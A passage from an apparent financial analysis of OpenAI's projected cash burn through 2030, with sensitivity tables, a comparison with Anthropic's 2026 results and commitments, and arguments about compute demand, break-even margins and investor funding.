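### Testing the July forecast

The next table uses illustrative cases to show how much errors in the forecast would change the $278 billion. The last column subtracts the $173 billion that OpenAI has already lined up.

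| 2026 to 2030, $ billion | Cash burn | Change | Cash still to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| July forecast | 278 | – | 105 |
| Revenue 10% lower, serving costs fall too | 311 | +33 | 138 |
| Revenue 10% lower, no savings | 362 | +84 | 189 |
| Computing costs 10% higher | 364 | +86 | 191 |
| Revenue 10% lower with no savings, and computing 10% higher | 448 | +170 | 275 |
| Revenue growth one year late, serving costs fall too | 400 | +122 | 227 |
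| Revenue growth one year late, no savings | 592 | +314 | 419 |

If revenue is 10% lower than projected, OpenAI loses $84 billion of sales. At a 39% gross margin, it spends 61 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, so it could save about $51 billion and burn $33 billion more. But if its contracts require it to keep paying for unused capacity, the whole $84 billion adds to the burn.

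Lost sales would add more to the burn at higher margins, because OpenAI would save less by serving fewer customers. The July forecast probably assumes an average margin of about 65%. At that margin, the 10% shortfall would add $55 billion to the burn instead of $33 billion.

A short delay in growth would be enough to cause a 10% revenue shortfall. Suppose OpenAI planned for annual revenue of $36 billion, $90 billion, $141 billion, $223 billion and $350 billion, one of many paths that add up to $840 billion. If growth stalled for a little over three months and then continued at the planned pace, the five-year total would be about 10% lower. OpenAI's annualized revenue had already been flat for two months by the end of November 2026.

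If growth came a year late, revenue through 2030 would total $526 billion, 37% below the forecast. Revenue in 2030 alone would be $223 billion, close to HSBC's estimate of $213 billion. OpenAI would burn $592 billion if it kept spending as planned, but it would almost certainly cut spending, so that figure is more useful for gauging the size of the cuts than for predicting the burn.

#### The margin OpenAI needs in 2030

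OpenAI could burn more cash than expected and still succeed if it ended the period with a business that covers its own costs. The next table shows the estimated gross margin it would need to break even in 2030. The estimate uses research computing costs of $111 billion, the average for 2029 and 2030 in the February forecast, and sets all other costs at 31% of revenue, their share in the July totals.

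| Revenue in 2030, $ billion | Research computing, $ billion | Other costs, $ billion | Gross margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 (OpenAI) | 111 | 109 | 63% |
| 213 (HSBC) | 111 | 66 | 83% |
| 213 (HSBC) | 55 | 66 | 57% |

With the revenue it expects, OpenAI would need a margin near the top of the 52% to 67% range it forecast in February. With the revenue HSBC forecasts for it, OpenAI would need a better margin than most software companies achieve, or would have to halve its research computing. The July forecast includes more computing than the February one, so the required margins could well be higher.

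### Anthropic's results

Anthropic also trains leading models and rents a lot of computing power, but it comes close to covering its costs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's loss on the same basis, including stock-based pay, was about $13.5 billion.

To adjust for how Anthropic counts sales, the last column below removes 16%, roughly the share its cloud partners keep, from all its revenue. At that rate the adjustment is too large, because Anthropic also sells directly.

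| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic, as reported | Anthropic, less partners' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 10.0 | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| Operating costs, $ billion | −23.5 | −17.5 | −14.8 |
| **Operating loss, $ billion** | **−13.5** | **−0.6** | **−0.6** |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 | $0.04 |

Rolfes uses a bigger correction of 30%, which would leave Anthropic with $11.9 billion of revenue, still more than OpenAI.

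Anthropic's loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without them, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. In the second quarter it made $974 million, although Rolfes had warned beforehand that a temporary discount on computing from SpaceX would inflate that result.

So a company can develop leading models without losing as much as OpenAI does. OpenAI's research costs in the first quarter equaled about 80% of Anthropic's total spending on operations in the second quarter. Free users explain much less of the difference between the companies, since they cost OpenAI about $4 billion in all of 2025, according to figures Sevilla and colleagues cite.

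OpenAI chose to develop more kinds of products than Anthropic. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, contrasts OpenAI's work on video, a web browser, a consumer device and robots with Anthropic's focus on business customers, who provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. At the time, OpenAI expected its cash burn to equal 57% of revenue in both 2026 and 2027, but it now expects about 129% in 2026. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028 but had already made an operating profit by the second quarter of 2026.

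OpenAI's losses come partly from its choice to spend on research, but also from selling less to businesses than Anthropic does, which cutting research wouldn't fix.

#### Anthropic's own commitments

Anthropic has made spending commitments on a similar scale, totaling $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments not included in that total. Together, these come to 18 or 19 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue after subtracting the partners' share. OpenAI's $730 billion of signed cloud contracts are about 18 times its own revenue.

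This is a recent change. In April, Rolfes wrote in *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly $96 billion in infrastructure obligations, only about a twelfth of OpenAI's. Anthropic's results in 2026 therefore show that an AI company can nearly cover its costs at its current size, but they don't show it can pay for an expansion like OpenAI's. Both companies are counting on enormous future sales, but Anthropic is starting with much smaller losses. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market listing raised another $100 billion.

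### The arguments for and against the plan

#### Is computing capacity holding back sales?

Altman argued in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. Smith reported that a company spokesman said "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today".

Anthropic's third quarter supports them. The company ran short of computing capacity and bought more on short contracts. Its filing says such computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year deals. Nolan writes that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of this. Four percent of its revenue for the quarter is about $0.7 billion. That figure excludes any sales it lost for lack of chips, but it is small next to OpenAI's adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter.

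The argument has also weakened since Altman made it. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November while its spending rose, and The Information has reported unsold servers. If capacity were still the main limit on sales, buyers would be competing for those servers.

#### Could OpenAI stop losing money if it wanted to?

Friar, the chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that OpenAI had healthy margins and could break even if it wanted to. At a 39% margin, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have produced $3.9 billion of gross profit. Sales, marketing and administration cost $2.9 billion in the first quarter. If those costs had stayed the same, OpenAI would have had $1 billion left for research. To break even, it would have had to cut research spending almost 90% from its first-quarter level. With so little research, it would soon fall behind competitors that release new models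 every few months.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew in the third quarter because costs rose by about $1.24 for every dollar of added revenue. The loss still shrank relative to revenue, which supporters can cite as progress. If costs kept rising by $1.24 per dollar of added revenue, the loss would keep falling towards 24 cents per dollar of revenue without ever reaching zero. To break even, OpenAI has to add less than $1 of costs for each dollar of added revenue, which it could do by slowing the growth of research spending.

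鲍 argues that price cuts reduce OpenAI's profits and make it more dependent on outside money. Lower prices and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still grew by 47%. A price war therefore needn't stop growth, as long as computing costs fall at least as fast as model prices.

#### How much spending can OpenAI slow down?

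Rolfes argues that OpenAI's obligations are fixed while its revenue isn't. He cited the Oracle contract, which averages $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion in revenue he then expected for that year. OpenAI now forecasts $105 billion in revenue for 2027, but if its sales stayed at their November level, the Oracle payments would still exceed its revenue.

Bernstein's estimate probably overstates OpenAI's bill for 2027, since OpenAI pays only as the sites open, and delays or cancellations could still reduce the payments, according to 杨's summary of the estimate. Smith reported that OpenAI had also planned to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity for unexpected demand. If OpenAI hasn't signed contracts for all of that capacity, it could cut enough spending to offset a large part of the $84 billion it would lose in a 10% revenue shortfall.

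If OpenAI has committed $665 billion to cloud providers, only about $191 billion of the July computing forecast remains uncommitted, and saving $84 billion would mean cutting 44% of that remainder. Such a cut may be possible in 2029 or 2030 but would be very hard in 2027, when more of the spending is presumably already under contract.

#### Will investors keep paying?

Smith warned that OpenAI's strategy needs almost constant fundraising and could backfire if markets lose interest in AI. A year later, investors balked at the autumn funding round. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors often accept years of losses from a fast-growing company. Uber accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. But OpenAI expects to burn more than that in 2026 alone, so Uber's example doesn't show that investors will be patient with sums this large.

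Rolfes, who is usually critical of OpenAI, wrote in July that the company had enough cash to postpone its listing. But he expected it to burn about $27 billion in 2026, and the figure is now $45 billion.

Even if OpenAI meets its own cash forecast, it could be worth much less than its investors paid. According to Rolfes, the March valuation of $852 billion made sense only if OpenAI generated $95 billion to $105 billion of free cash flow in 2030. OpenAI's February forecast for that year was $39 billion. On the same assumptions, a $1.25 trillion valuation would require roughly $140 billion to $155 billion.

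### What OpenAI would do with less money

If OpenAI raised only half of the $105 billion it still needs, it would have to save about $53 billion by 2030, or 9% of its likely spending on training. The cut would still feel significant to researchers because most of it would have to come in 2028 or later.

Training less doesn't by itself save OpenAI money if it has already committed to renting the chips. It could use them to serve customers if there were enough demand, or try to rent them to someone else. To get most of the savings, it would have to take delivery of less capacity.

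Delays are probably the easiest way to do that. In the earlier example, opening a one-gigawatt data center a year late reduced OpenAI's payments through 2030 by $14 billion, so delaying almost four gigawatts by a year would save the whole $53 billion. Large construction projects often run late anyway, and a supplier may prefer a delay to a customer that can't pay. But OpenAI would still owe most of the money after 2030, and it would have less capacity to sell in the meantime.

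OpenAI could also accept a lower valuation and sell more shares to raise the same amount. Its leaders have resisted this. Rolfes writes that in June, advisers reportedly offered them a choice between listing in 2026 below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027, and that Altman refused to lower the target. By autumn they had cut the valuation they sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, so they may be more flexible when they need the money.

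If the shortfall were much larger, OpenAI would have to renegotiate its contracts. HSBC expected the biggest partners to allow some flexibility, because they would lose more if OpenAI ran out of cash. Microsoft set a good precedent by accepting a cap on its revenue share, which gave up tens of billions of dollars of possible income from a company it partly owns. Oracle and the specialist cloud providers are less able to make concessions, because they have their own lenders to repay.
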